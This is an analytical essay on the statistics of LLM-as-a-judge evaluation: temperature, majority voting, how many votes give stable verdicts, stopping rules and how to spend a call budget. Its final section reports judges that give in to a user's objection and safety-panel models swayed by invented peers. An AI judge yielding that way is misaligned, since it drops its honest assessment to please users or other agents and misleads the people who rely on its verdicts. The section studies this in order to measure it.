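If the three rationales diverge at a single word, greedy decoding picks the most probable word and returns A every time. A sampled call returns B with probability 0.6, so a majority vote over 11 independent sampled calls returns B with probability about 0.75.

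Lower temperatures make the most probable rationale more common. The table shows how often the judge returns B:

| Temperature | One call | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 11% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Below a temperature of about 0.42, A is the more likely verdict, so voting makes B rarer. At 0.2, 11 calls give almost the same result as one greedy call, at 11 times the cost, so voting at a low temperature isn't necessarily a compromise between the two approaches.

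If B is the right verdict, sampling at temperature 1 is clearly better. If A is right, greedy decoding is always correct, while the majority vote over 11 sampled calls is correct only a quarter of the time. Sampling should help when several rationales lead to the right verdict but the most probable rationale does not. It should hurt when the most probable rationale is sound and the others lead to the same wrong verdict.

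The result of greedy decoding can also depend on how the rationales are phrased. If both rationales for B began with the same word, that word would have probability 0.6, so greedy decoding would choose it and end at B.

If a judge writes only its verdict, with probabilities of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, greedy decoding returns B in one call, while a majority vote over 11 samples returns B 75% of the time. Changing the temperature doesn't change which verdict is more probable, so sampling and voting uses more calls to approximate the result of one greedy call.

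### Rating Roulette with sampling switched off

Haldar and Hockenmaier also tested whether greedy decoding could replace the three repeated runs of their summary-checking judges at a temperature of 0.6. The table shows the balanced accuracy with greedy decoding and how many percentage points it fell below the sampled results.

| Judge | Accuracy with sampling off | Below one sampled run | Below the majority of three |
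|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.4% | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 69.3% | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.2% | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that removing the variation hurts performance. The evidence for this is weak when greedy decoding is compared with a single sampled run, because none of the losses is larger than the ordinary variation between sampled runs. The standard deviation between those runs was 2.1 points for Llama, 0.5 for DeepSeek and 0.3 for Qwen3. The gap between greedy decoding and the majority vote is stronger evidence. For DeepSeek and Qwen3, the majority vote was also more accurate than the best of the three single runs.

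DeepSeek and Qwen3 are reasoning models, so their results fit the example above. Llama's result is harder to explain, because the prompt asked for a single number. If Llama wrote only that number, many sampled votes would converge on its greedy verdict. Three votes can still beat both one sampled call and greedy decoding if the judge is slightly more likely to be wrong than right on many items, because three votes get some of those items right and greedy decoding gets none. Chance may also have contributed, since Llama's accuracy varied so much between runs.

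Asking the judges to think step by step made little difference. Majority-vote accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points, and each judge's repeated judgments agreed slightly less often. However, two of the three judges already reasoned without being asked.

### Four votes at three temperatures

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compared votes at temperatures of 1, 0.2 and 0. The judges were Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B, both with reasoning switched off. They chose the better of two answers on 40 items. Half the items came from LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which answer follows instructions, and half came from JudgeBench, which has answers that are objectively right or wrong.

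Each group of four votes used two wordings of the prompt and showed the answers in both orders for each wording. The votes in a group could therefore differ even if each prompt always produced the same verdict. Feng and colleagues collected eight such groups per item at each temperature, or 320 in total.

They also sent each prompt in four separate calls to measure how much the verdict varied for the same input. At temperature 1, two calls to Qwen with the same prompt and order disagreed 35.4% of the time. The rate fell to 8.3% at temperature 0.2 and 0.6% at zero. For Gemma, it fell from 4.5% to almost zero.

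Whether lowering the temperature made Qwen's votes more accurate depended on the rule for ties. Under the original rule, an answer wins only if it gets more votes than every other verdict, including "tie" and unreadable replies. Otherwise the group abstains, which counts as a failure. The alternative rule differs only when each answer gets two votes. A coin toss then picks the winner, which is worth half a correct verdict on average.

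The table shows the change in accuracy from temperature 1 to temperature zero, in percentage points:

| Judge | Tie rule | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Abstain | −1.88 | −14.43 to 10.68 |
| Qwen | Coin toss | +7.97 | −0.87 to 16.81 |
| Gemma | Abstain | −0.31 | −5.26 to 4.63 |
| Gemma | Coin toss | +0.16 | −4.52 to 4.83 |

All four intervals include zero, so these 40 items don't show whether temperature zero makes the votes more or less accurate. The tie rule does matter for Qwen, whose two estimates differ by 9.84 points, with an interval of 1.68 to 18.01. That difference is exactly half the increase in two–two splits, which rose from 19.06% of groups to 38.75%.

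Further data favor temperature zero for Qwen, at least with the coin toss. The estimated change was positive in every later collection, and pooling 240 items gave a gain of 2.88 points, with an interval of 1.02 to 4.73. Feng and colleagues decided to pool the items after seeing the results, so this is weaker evidence than a planned test. Still, a gain makes sense for a judge that gives its verdict without reasoning first, because temperature zero directly returns the more probable verdict for a given prompt, while four votes at temperature 1 can miss it.

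This also makes the result compatible with Haldar and Hockenmaier's. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared one greedy run with three sampled ones, using reasoning judges that could reach a verdict in several ways. Feng and colleagues used the same number of votes at both temperatures, and those votes still varied in wording and order at temperature zero.

### Why temperature zero produced more ties

Most of Qwen's ties at temperature zero occurred because it chose whichever answer came first. When each order is shown twice, this gives each answer two votes. Feng and colleagues recorded 929 two–two splits at temperature zero across five collections, and in 905 of them all four calls had chosen the first answer. At temperature 1, random variation breaks many of these ties, sometimes in favor of the right answer and sometimes the wrong one.

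The paper gives a simple example of how this can affect accuracy. Suppose two judges each pick the right answer 60% of the time on average. One is 60% accurate in either order. The other always picks the right answer when it comes first, but only 20% of the time when it comes second. Each judge votes four times, twice in each order.

| | No effect of order | Strong effect of order |
|---|---|---|
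| Two–two splits | 34.6% | 64.0% |
| Accuracy if ties abstain | 47.5% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy with a coin toss | 64.8% | 68.0% |

Both judges favor the right answer equally often, but the judge with the strong position preference does worse under one rule and better under the other.

Under the original rule, temperature zero reduced Qwen's wrong verdicts by 12.81 points (interval 2.56 to 23.07) but raised abstentions by 14.69 points. This may be a good trade if abstentions go to a human reviewer. Feng and colleagues estimate that temperature zero does less total harm as long as an abstention is less than 87% as harmful as a wrong verdict. This holds across their intervals only below 16.5%, which might still include a safety filter whose mistakes are very harmful.

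Counting ties as failures can make voting less accurate than a single call, as it did for groups of four votes on 120 other items. A comparison of temperatures that gives only majority-vote accuracy should therefore also include how ties were scored.

### Variation between wordings

Qwen's verdict also depended more on the wording of the prompt at temperature zero. Feng and colleagues measured this dependence, correcting for chance variation between calls, and found that it rose from 0.011 at temperature 1 to 0.054 at zero. It rose for every type of rewording they tried. Gemma showed a smaller increase.

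Suppose a judge gives verdict A a probability of 0.6 under one wording and 0.4 under another. At temperature 1, both wordings return a mix of verdicts, and the difference between them is hard to see in a few calls. At temperature zero, the first always returns A and the second always returns B. Lowering the temperature doesn't change the judge's underlying probabilities, but it moves the variation from between repeated calls to between wordings.

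### How the task and the verdict format matter

Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied a wider range of temperatures, from 0.01 to 3.0. They gave two main judges 500 items and repeated each condition ten times. The judges compared two answers directly, scored each answer from 1 to 10, or compared both with a reference answer. In each format, one prompt asked only for the verdict and another asked for a brief explanation before the verdict.

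The table gives results for one judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, on 350 items with human verdicts. "Repeats that agree" is the share of consecutive repeats with the same verdict. Each cell gives the figure for temperature 0.01, then the figure for temperature 1.

| Verdict format | Explanation first | Agreement with humans | Repeats that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | No | 61% / 62% | 98% / 96% |
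| Direct comparison | Yes | 59% / 59% | 94% / 90% |
| Separate scores | No | 54% / 54% | 95% / 87% |
| Separate scores | Yes | 54% / 53% | 91% / 82% |
| Reference answer | No | 58% / 56% | 94% / 89% |
| Reference answer | Yes | 58% / 57% | 90% / 84% |

Raising the temperature to 1 made the verdicts less repeatable but hardly changed their agreement with humans. Verdicts based on separate scores lost the most repeatability, probably because a one-point change in either score can turn a tie into a win. Prompts that asked for an explanation also gave less repeatable verdicts, perhaps because the reasoning sometimes differs between runs.

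The task also mattered. On 150 harder questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, the same judge's separate scores without an explanation agreed with the reference verdicts 70% of the time at temperature 0.01 and 64% at 1. Another model, GPT-5.4, supplied the reference verdicts, so they may contain errors.

At temperature 3.0, up to 49% of Qwen3-Next's replies were unreadable because the judge no longer followed the required format. These replies count as disagreements, which accounts for part of the fall in accuracy at that temperature.

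Li and colleagues suggest that a majority vote over high-temperature samples might be more robust than one low-temperature call. Their results make this plausible at temperature 1, where single calls are about as accurate as at 0.01 but vary more. They report agreement rates only for single calls, though, so how much voting would help is unknown. At temperature 3, the many missing verdicts would have to be handled before a vote could be taken.

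In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues tested how reasoning affects the variation between repeated judgments, which voting relies on. They ran Gemma 4 on 32 items at temperature 1, with and without up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning raised the disagreement between identical calls from 1.3% to 9.3%, and a later test on 80 new items confirmed an increase. The four-vote groups were right 80.1% of the time with reasoning and 75.4% without it, but with so few items the improvement could be chance.

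Reasoning also seemed to make Gemma less sensitive to wording, whereas lowering Qwen's temperature made it more sensitive. If reasoning has this effect more generally, repeated calls to a reasoning judge would capture some of the variation that a non-reasoning judge shows only when the prompt changes.

### Measures that hardly change with temperature

Some studies report that temperature has little effect on judges, possibly because of what they measured. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a test that doesn't need human labels. For each of 650 questions, a judge compares six answers in every possible pairing and in both orders. SAGE measures the share of pairs on which the judge prefers different answers in the two orders, or calls a tie in only one of them. It also measures how many verdicts would have to change for them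 all to fit a single ranking.

Both measures stayed nearly constant across the temperatures tested. The paper interprets this as evidence that they reflect a judge's basic reasoning ability rather than the effects of sampling.

But a stable total can hide a change in its parts. The measurements by Feng, Meng and colleagues make it possible to calculate how often Qwen's verdicts for the two orders would disagree, which is essentially the first SAGE measure. (It is the disagreement between identical calls plus twice the part of the variation that depends on order.)

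| Temperature | Same prompt, same order | Same prompt, opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.4% | 48.5% |
| 0.2 | 8.3% | 44.9% |
| 0 | 0.6% | 46.6% |

Disagreement between the two orders barely changed, even though repeated calls went from highly variable at temperature 1 to almost identical at zero. Much of the disagreement was random at temperature 1, while nearly all of it came from the order of the answers at zero. This difference matters a great deal for voting, although the last column alone doesn't show it. More calls can average out random disagreement, but a preference for the first answer persists until the order changes.

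Rank correlation can miss an effect of temperature too. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, it stayed near 0.88 while the standard deviation of repeated scores rose from 0.07 to 1.01. But the correlation used the average of each response's five scores, and averaging reduces a standard deviation of 1.01 to about 0.45. The responses also covered seven levels of sycophancy, which a model had produced by repeatedly rewriting neutral replies to be more or less sycophantic. Random errors of that size would rarely put a very sycophantic reply below a very blunt one, but they could easily reverse two neighboring levels, which is closer to a judge's task when comparing two good answers.

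### Where to spend the extra calls

Voting can change accuracy by at most the pairwise disagreement rate, because a single call never differs from the most common verdict more often than two calls differ from each other. For Qwen at temperature zero, voting over many repeats of one prompt could therefore change accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. For Gemma 4 without reasoning, the limit is 4.5 points even at temperature 1. For Qwen at temperature 1, the limit is 35 points, so voting could raise or lower accuracy far more.

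The limit can be higher than this at temperature zero. In Ayyagari's tests of hosted judges, repeated runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on 14.7% of the MT-Bench comparisons. Voting would make such a judge's published results more repeatable, but the winning verdict would be the one that numerical differences between calls produced most often. That verdict may differ from the one the judge reaches most often when it samples its reasoning, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to be more accurate.

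When a judge writes only a verdict, repeating an identical call at temperature zero adds little information if the calls nearly always agree. It is usually better to make one call with each order of the answers, then use any remaining calls on other wordings of the prompt. If the judge favors a particular position or wording, the calls will disagree, and the results will show this as long as the tie rule doesn't hide it.

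The case for sampling at the model's normal temperature is stronger when the judge reasons before giving its verdict. Sampling lets the vote draw on several rationales, and the split gives some indication of how close the item was. There is still little evidence that sampling also makes the verdict more accurate, and most of it comes from Haldar and Hockenmaier's one summary benchmark.

A user with a few hundred labeled items can test this by comparing one greedy call, a vote at temperature zero and a vote at the normal temperature. Both votes should use the same number of calls, mix of orders and wordings, and tie rule, because a difference in any of these could look like an effect of temperature.

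## How many votes a stable verdict needs

The number of votes needed depends mainly on how evenly the judge's verdicts on an item are split. If a judge returns its most common verdict 90% of the time, a majority of three calls returns that verdict with more than 95% probability. If the judge returns it only 56% of the time, the same reliability takes about 185 calls. "Stable" means only that the vote agrees with the judge's most common verdict, which may be wrong.

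### A formula for one item

Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and each call independently returns the modal one with probability p. Out of n votes, the modal verdict gets np on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). It wins if it gets more than n/2, so on average it exceeds that threshold by n(p − ½).

A normally distributed quantity falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean only 5% of the time. For 95% probability of returning the modal verdict, the average margin should therefore equal 1.645 standard deviations:

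n(p − ½) = z√(np(1 − p)), with z = 1.645

Solving for n gives

n ≈ z²p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

The more familiar value of 1.96 is unnecessary here because it allows for errors in both directions, and an unusually large majority for the modal verdict does no harm. The table compares the formula's result with the smallest odd number of votes that reaches 95% under the exact binomial calculation.

| Probability of the modal verdict | Formula | Exact |
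|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 4.8 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 64.9 | 67 |
| 0.56 | 185.2 | 187 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of votes needed when n is small. At p = 0.8 it gives five votes, which return the modal verdict 94.2% of the time, compared with 96.7% for seven votes.

When p is close to one half, halving its distance from one half roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. At p = 0.51, the formula gives nearly 6,800 votes. At exactly one half there is no modal verdict, and the vote is equally likely to go either way however many calls the user makes.

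With three or more verdicts, if the two most likely ones have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the corresponding formula is

n ≈ z²(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / (p₁ − p₂)²

A judge that returns A half the time, B 40% of the time and "tie" 10% of the time needs about 240 votes.

### Why an average curve rises fast and then flattens

Studies of repeated judging usually report an average over many items. Suppose a benchmark has 70 easy items with p = 0.98 and 30 hard ones with p = 0.6. The table shows how often a vote returns the modal verdict.

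| Votes | Easy items | Hard items | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 60.0% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 64.8% | 89.4% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 68.3% | 90.5% |
| 11 | 100.0% | 75.3% | 92.6% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 84.6% | 95.4% |
| 51 | 100.0% | 92.7% | 97.8% |

Going from one vote to three adds 2.8 points, partly because it removes nearly all the variation on the easy items. After that, only the hard items can improve, and they improve slowly. From 11 votes, gaining another 2.8 points takes 14 more votes.

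If all 100 items had p = 0.866, the average for a single vote would be the same, but three votes would reach 95%. The average minority share therefore doesn't determine how many votes a benchmark needs. Some verdicts can also be less than 95% reliable when the average is 95%. At 25 votes, the majority vote on a hard item still differs from the modal verdict about 15% of the time.

### Fifty trials with two judges

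In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan measured such a curve with real judges. The test had 29 tasks in ten categories, including coding, writing, mathematics and ethics. Each task came with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, chosen to be close in quality. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1, with the answers in random order each time.

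Yagubyan took the majority of the 50 verdicts as the reference. For each number of votes from 1 to 50, he or she then simulated 500 votes by drawing that many verdicts at random from the 50, and checked how often the majority matched the reference. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time. The table shows how many verdicts were needed to match 90% and 95% of the time. A task counted as hard if the minority share, averaged over the two judges, was at least 10%.

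| Tasks | Average minority share | Votes for 90% | Votes for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 13.6% | 3 | 11 |
| 14 easy | 2.9% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 hard | 23.6% | 15 | more than 50 |

The hard tasks were mostly in coding, writing and reasoning, while verdicts rarely varied on knowledge questions or roleplay. But the tasks with inconsistent verdicts differed between judges. On ethics questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time, while GPT-4.1-mini had an average minority share of 27%.

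Results for individual tasks vary even more. GPT-4o-mini had a minority share of 44% on two tasks and 46% on two others, for which the formula gives about 185 and 420 votes. At the other extreme, the task-by-task tables show no dissent at all on 11 tasks for GPT-4o-mini and 14 for GPT-4.1-mini. (Yagubyan's summary gives 8 and 10, but the reported medians fit the longer tables.)

Independent votes would produce roughly this curve. If every task is treated as a choice between two verdicts, the binomial calculation applied to the 58 minority shares in the tables gives about 94% at 11 votes, close to the reported 95%.

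### Limits of the 11-vote figure

The reference verdict is the majority of the same judge's verdicts, so the 95% measures consistency. Yagubyan describes verdicts that differ from this reference as "incorrect outcomes" and estimates 13.6 of them per run on a benchmark of 100 questions. But the two judges' majorities agreed on only 22 of the 29 tasks. If each task had one right verdict, at least one judge's reference was wrong on each of the other seven.

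The reference, a majority of 50 votes, can also differ from the modal verdict. On an item with p = 0.56, the two match only about 80% of the time. The simulation doesn't account for this uncertainty because it draws from the same 50 verdicts that define the reference. It apparently samples with replacement, since otherwise agreement on the hard tasks would reach 100% once all 50 verdicts were drawn.

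Random presentation order also adds variation. Suppose a judge picks one answer 90% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. If the order is random on each call, p is 0.7 and the formula gives about 14 votes. With equal numbers of calls in each order, the number falls to about 12, because the mix of orders no longer varies by chance. A judge that always chose the first answer would have a minority share near 50% with random order, even though its verdict would never change within either order.

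Yagubyan also uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the one GPT-4o-mini wrote. If "A" in the recorded verdicts means the answer shown first, a judge that consistently preferred one answer would appear to switch verdicts whenever the order changed. This ambiguity makes some of the minority shares hard to interpret.

A further problem is the temperature. The curve comes from verdicts at temperature 1, yet Yagubyan cites it in support of a minimum of ten trials at temperature zero. In a separate test with ten trials per task at temperature zero, the average minority share was only 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. A single verdict therefore matched the majority about 97% and 92% of the time, respectively, which leaves much less for voting to improve. (Elsewhere, Yagubyan suggests three to five repetitions at temperature zero, which fits these figures better.)

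All of GPT-4.1-mini's remaining variation came from seven tasks, where the minority share averaged about a third and reached 50% on one. Ten votes on every task would waste most of the calls on the other 22 tasks and still leave some of the seven undecided. Using fewer trials may also explain part of the drop in minority share. For a judge evenly split between two verdicts, the expected minority share is 44% over 50 trials but 38% over ten.

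According to the results table, 15 votes reach 90% on high-variance questions, and even 50 don't reach 95%. The abstract can also mislead readers here, because it reports that 11 trials give 95% on average, "rising to 15 for high-variance questions", which sounds as if 15 votes would reach 95% on those questions.

Finally, both judges come from one company, and the test is deliberately hard because it compares similar answers. A benchmark that mostly compares strong answers with weak ones would need fewer votes.

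### Votes and accuracy in rubric checking

Accuracy may stop improving long before the verdicts become stable. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured accuracy against human labels. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, contains 2,458 items. Each pairs a model's output with one requirement (a "rubric"), and the judge decides whether the output meets it. Some outputs are long research reports, and others are records of a coding agent's work that average 49,400 tokens.

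Peng and colleagues ran each of six judges nine times at temperature 1 on the same fifth of the benchmark. The table shows how many points voting added to each judge's score on the coding records, compared with a single vote. The score is balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of requirement.

| Votes | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.1 | Seed 2.0 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
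|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +3.3 | +2.3 | +1.7 | +1.1 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| 5 | +4.3 | +3.0 | +2.0 | +1.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 7 | +4.5 | +3.0 | +2.1 | +2.1 | +0.4 | −1.3 |
| 9 | +4.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.8 | +0.6 | −3.6 |

The changes were smaller on the research reports, from −0.2 to +1.2 points. Peng and colleagues conclude that three to five votes are a reasonable starting point, since most of the gain appears by then.

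GPT-OSS-120B got worse with more votes because it was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding items. On those items, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time, a majority of three 6.5% and a majority of seven 2.4%. The figure for nine votes had to be zero because Peng and colleagues used the same nine runs to select these items. New runs would probably produce a few correct majorities.

The exact gains are uncertain. In the full set of coding items, only 145 of 843 requirements are unmet, so a fifth of the set would contain about 29, or roughly seven per category. Balanced accuracy gives these few items as much weight as all the others combined, so changing the verdict on one of them would move the overall score by nearly two points. The nine-vote results are especially noisy because nine runs give only one nine-vote majority per item. Still, five of the six judges gained at every number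 of votes, so the general improvement is more credible than any one figure.

These results are compatible with Yagubyan's much higher vote counts. On close items, the tenth or twentieth vote still makes the verdict more stable, but not more accurate if the most common verdict is wrong about as often as it is right.

### Stopping when the result is certain

The sample-size formula requires p, which the user doesn't know in advance. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If ten calls split 8–2, a 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.44 to 0.97, so the item could need anywhere from one vote to thousands. The user can instead decide after each call whether to make another.

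The safest rule is to stop when the remaining votes can't change the winner. With two possible verdicts and a maximum of 11 votes, this happens as soon as one verdict has six. The rule takes an average of 6.7 calls on the bridge item, where p is 0.9, and 9.3 for an evenly split judge.

With more than two possible verdicts, voting can stop early only once the leader's margin over the runner-up exceeds the number of votes left. *EMS* (2026), which applies voting to groups of models, proves that this condition guarantees the winner. The leader can meet it with fewer than six of eleven votes. If nine calls have split 5–2–2 among three verdicts, neither trailing verdict can catch up in the remaining two.

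*From Discovery to Decision* (2026) identifies this idea as deterministic curtailment, which Alling described in 1963. A looser version, stochastic curtailment, stops when the leader is very likely to win the full vote. Suppose the first three of 11 planned votes agree, and every value of p was equally plausible before voting. The leader then has a 97% chance of winning the full vote, so a user content with 95% could stop there.

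### Stopping when the result is probable

A different kind of rule estimates whether the leading answer would win with unlimited votes. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for repeated answers from language models, drawing on earlier work about when to stop asking crowdsourcing workers. Its method, Adaptive-Consistency, compares the two most common answers after each call.

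For a judge with two verdicts, the calculation starts from a uniform prior, which treats every long-run share between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the leading verdict has v₁ votes and the other has v₂, the updated distribution for the leader's long-run share is Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1). The probability that the leader is the modal verdict is the area under this distribution above one half.

When all n votes agree, that probability is 1 − (½)ⁿ⁺¹, which is 93.75% for three votes and 96.9% for four. At the 95% threshold that Aggarwal and colleagues used, voting can stop at 4–0, 6–1, 8–2 or 9–3. On the bridge item, this rule stops after four calls about two-thirds of the time and takes between five and six calls on average.

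Aggarwal and colleagues tested their method on 17 reasoning and coding datasets with three models. It needed 3.3 times fewer samples on average than taking a fixed number, usually 40, and lost less than 0.1 points of accuracy. The largest reduction, 7.9 times, came on evaluating logical expressions, a task with only a few possible answers. LLM judges usually have few possible verdicts too, so they may also need far fewer samples. But much of the reduction comes from the high starting point of 40, and a user who would otherwise make five calls can't save nearly as many.

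The 97% after four unanimous votes is an average over items with all possible values of p, not a guarantee for a particular item. If p is 0.6, the first four votes agree 15.5% of the time, and about one in six of those unanimous results favors the less likely verdict. The uniform prior is too optimistic for a benchmark made up of close calls and too cautious for one where the judge almost always repeats its verdict. Judges such as Yagubyan's fit neither description, because they have many perfectly stable items and a group of very unstable ones.

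Checking after every vote also makes a convincing lead more likely to appear by chance. Some newer rules limit the probability of error no matter how often the user checks. *BARS* (2026) describes one, the Martingale Majority Certificate, which stops only when the leader's margin exceeds an allowance for random variation. This allowance shrinks as votes accumulate, but more slowly than it would for a single check at the end. The stronger guarantee usually requires more votes.

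None of these probabilities measures how likely the verdict is to be true. *How Many Posterior Samples?* (2026) gives the same caution for voting in sensor measurements.

Early stopping takes longer, because the user must wait for each result before deciding whether to make another call. Sending calls in small batches is a reasonable compromise. Early stopping also exaggerates the leader's vote share, because voting tends to stop just after a run of agreement. With the 95% rule, the leader's average share on the bridge item would be about 94% when voting stops, although its true share is 90%. Leaderboards that average vote shares should therefore use a fixed number of votes per item.

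### More votes or more items

For an overall benchmark score, it is usually better to judge more items than to judge the same ones repeatedly. Suppose the score is the average share of "pass" verdicts over N randomly chosen items with n votes each. Its variance is

V_items / N + V_calls / (Nn)

where V_items is the variance between items in the probability of "pass", and V_calls is the average variance between calls on one item. Adding votes reduces only the second term, but adding items reduces both.

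Suppose V_items is 0.20 and V_calls is 0.04 (a pairwise disagreement of 8%). The table shows four ways to use about 1,000 calls.

| Items | Votes per item | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 points |
| 333 | 3 | 2.5 points |
| 200 | 5 | 3.2 points |
| 91 | 11 | 4.7 points |

One vote per item is best here, even though it leaves individual verdicts least stable. Repeated votes make more sense when new items are expensive, such as when experts must write them. If a new item costs as much as c calls, the best number of votes per item is about √(c × V_calls / V_items). With the same variances and c = 20, that is two votes.

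When no more items can be added to a set of 500, even unlimited votes would lower the standard error in this example only from 2.2 points to 2.0. Ayyagari, whose rankings showed the same pattern, recommends five runs.

Votes matter more if the question is whether the score on those same 500 items would repeat. The error then comes only from variation between calls, and five votes reduce it from 0.9 points to 0.4. Votes also matter more when a developer compares two versions of a model on the same items, because differences in difficulty between items largely cancel out. Even so, overall scores can be quite repeatable without voting. Peng and colleagues estimate that their six judges' single-run scores on the coding items had standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.08 points.

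A pilot can help a user choose between a single call and a vote. Feng and colleagues used initial measurements of their judges to make this choice in five settings they had specified in advance. On 120 new items, the chosen strategy beat the other by 5.89 points on average, with an interval of 4.48 to 7.30.

### Giving uncertain items more calls

When every item needs its own verdict or score, the user can make more calls for the items whose results vary most. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) introduces such a method for average scores. If an item's scores have variance σ² and the judge has scored it n times, the variance of its average is σ²/n. At each step, the judge scores the item with the largest σ²/n, so the number of calls per item ends up roughly proportional to its variance. This keeps the largest error on any item low.

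The variances are unknown in practice, so the method starts by scoring every item equally often, then uses cautious upper estimates of the variances. Saha and colleagues tested this on 1,000 answers, with 30 scores per answer from each of two small judges, and simulated further calls by drawing from those scores. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness scores, the method's largest error after 50,000 calls was 0.265 points, compared with 0.413 when every answer got the same number of calls. Equal allocation still had a largest error of 0.291 after 100,000 calls.

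Saha and colleagues conclude that their adaptive method needs about half as many calls as dividing them equally, which holds in four of their eight combinations of judge and quality measure. In the other four, 100,000 equally divided calls still gave more accurate results than 50,000 adaptive ones. The test also used far more calls than most users would make, with about 20 per answer in the initial phase alone, so it is weak evidence about how to divide a budget of three or five calls per answer.

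The best way to divide calls among items depends on the goal. An item whose scores have twice the standard deviation of another's should get four times as many calls to keep the largest error low, but only twice as many to make the overall average as precise as possible. The second rule is Neyman allocation, from 1934. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends this kind of calculation to several judges with different costs.

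In Yagubyan's data, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a ten-point scale, while the average gap between the two answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If the scores are independent, a judge needs about 54 scores per answer at the smaller gap, and 15 at the larger, to identify the higher-scoring answer with 95% probability.

Majority voting needs a limit on the number of calls per item, because a rule that always chose the most uncertain item would keep calling the judge on an evenly split one without settling it. Yagubyan suggests an initial 5 to 10 trials for every item and 20 to 50 for those that remain unclear. If an item is still close at the limit, the user can report it as undecided or send it to a person. *BARS* also allows its procedure to end without naming a winner.

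Some judges let a user find unstable items without repeating every call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns the probability that an answer meets a requirement. On a set of chemistry answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once in five runs, and every change occurred where the average probability was within 0.1 of one half. A user of such a judge could repeat only the calls that return a probability near one half. Luna, an LLM judge in the same study, repeated its verdict on 71 of 82 items.

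Adaptive allocation can go wrong if its statistical model doesn't fit the judge. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) simulated calls to two judges to estimate how many of 100 answers each would give the top score more than 75% of the time. With a flexible model of the scores, adaptive methods matched the final accuracy of equal allocation using 81% to 88% fewer calls. A second model did not allow for answers that one judge, Gemma 4 31B, scored either very high or very low. The adaptive methods concentrated their calls on those answers, and their 90% intervals contained the true count in only 13% to 23% of runs.

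The next call can go to a different judge. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) presents a rule that calls another judge only if its verdict is expected to add information to the verdicts already collected. When the panel included four exact copies of an existing judge, the rule stopped calling them once their verdicts added no new information.

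## Errors that repeated votes share

Repeated votes share errors caused by anything that influences every call, such as a user's objection, the wording of the prompt or the judge's own strictness. Voting can't average out these errors, so fixing them requires changing what the calls have in common.

### What voting does to a pressured verdict

Suppose a user objects to the "Yes" on the bridge item, and the judge then switches to "No" with probability 0.7. If three separate conversations each contain the objection, the majority vote switches to "No" with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. The table shows this probability for more votes and for a judge that is less likely to switch.

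| One call | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.922 |
| 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.163 | 0.078 |

Taking the majority of five votes raises the rate of sycophantic verdicts by 13.7 percentage points when each call has a 70% chance of producing one, and lowers it by the same amount when that chance is 30%.

A judge's average rate of yielding doesn't show how much voting will help. Suppose a judge yields 90% of the time on a quarter of the items and 10% of the time on the rest, which averages 30%. A majority vote of five lowers the average only to about 25%, because voting raises the rate on the vulnerable quarter to 99%. If the judge yielded 30% of the time on every item, the same vote would lower the average to about 16%. Real judges may well vary this much from item to item, since the models in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* gave in far more often on personal choices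 than on established facts.

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, observed both effects in one experiment. Six open models judged whether 200 items from each of six datasets were safe. Each model judged each item alone, then again after a message from six invented peers, who either all gave the wrong label or all abstained. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models labeled it unsafe.

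| | Average model, peers abstain | Average model, peers wrong | Panel, peers abstain | Panel, peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless items flagged | 56.5% | 87.5% | 43.0% | 100% |
| Harmful items missed | 8.2% | 22.1% | 6.3% | 7.7% |

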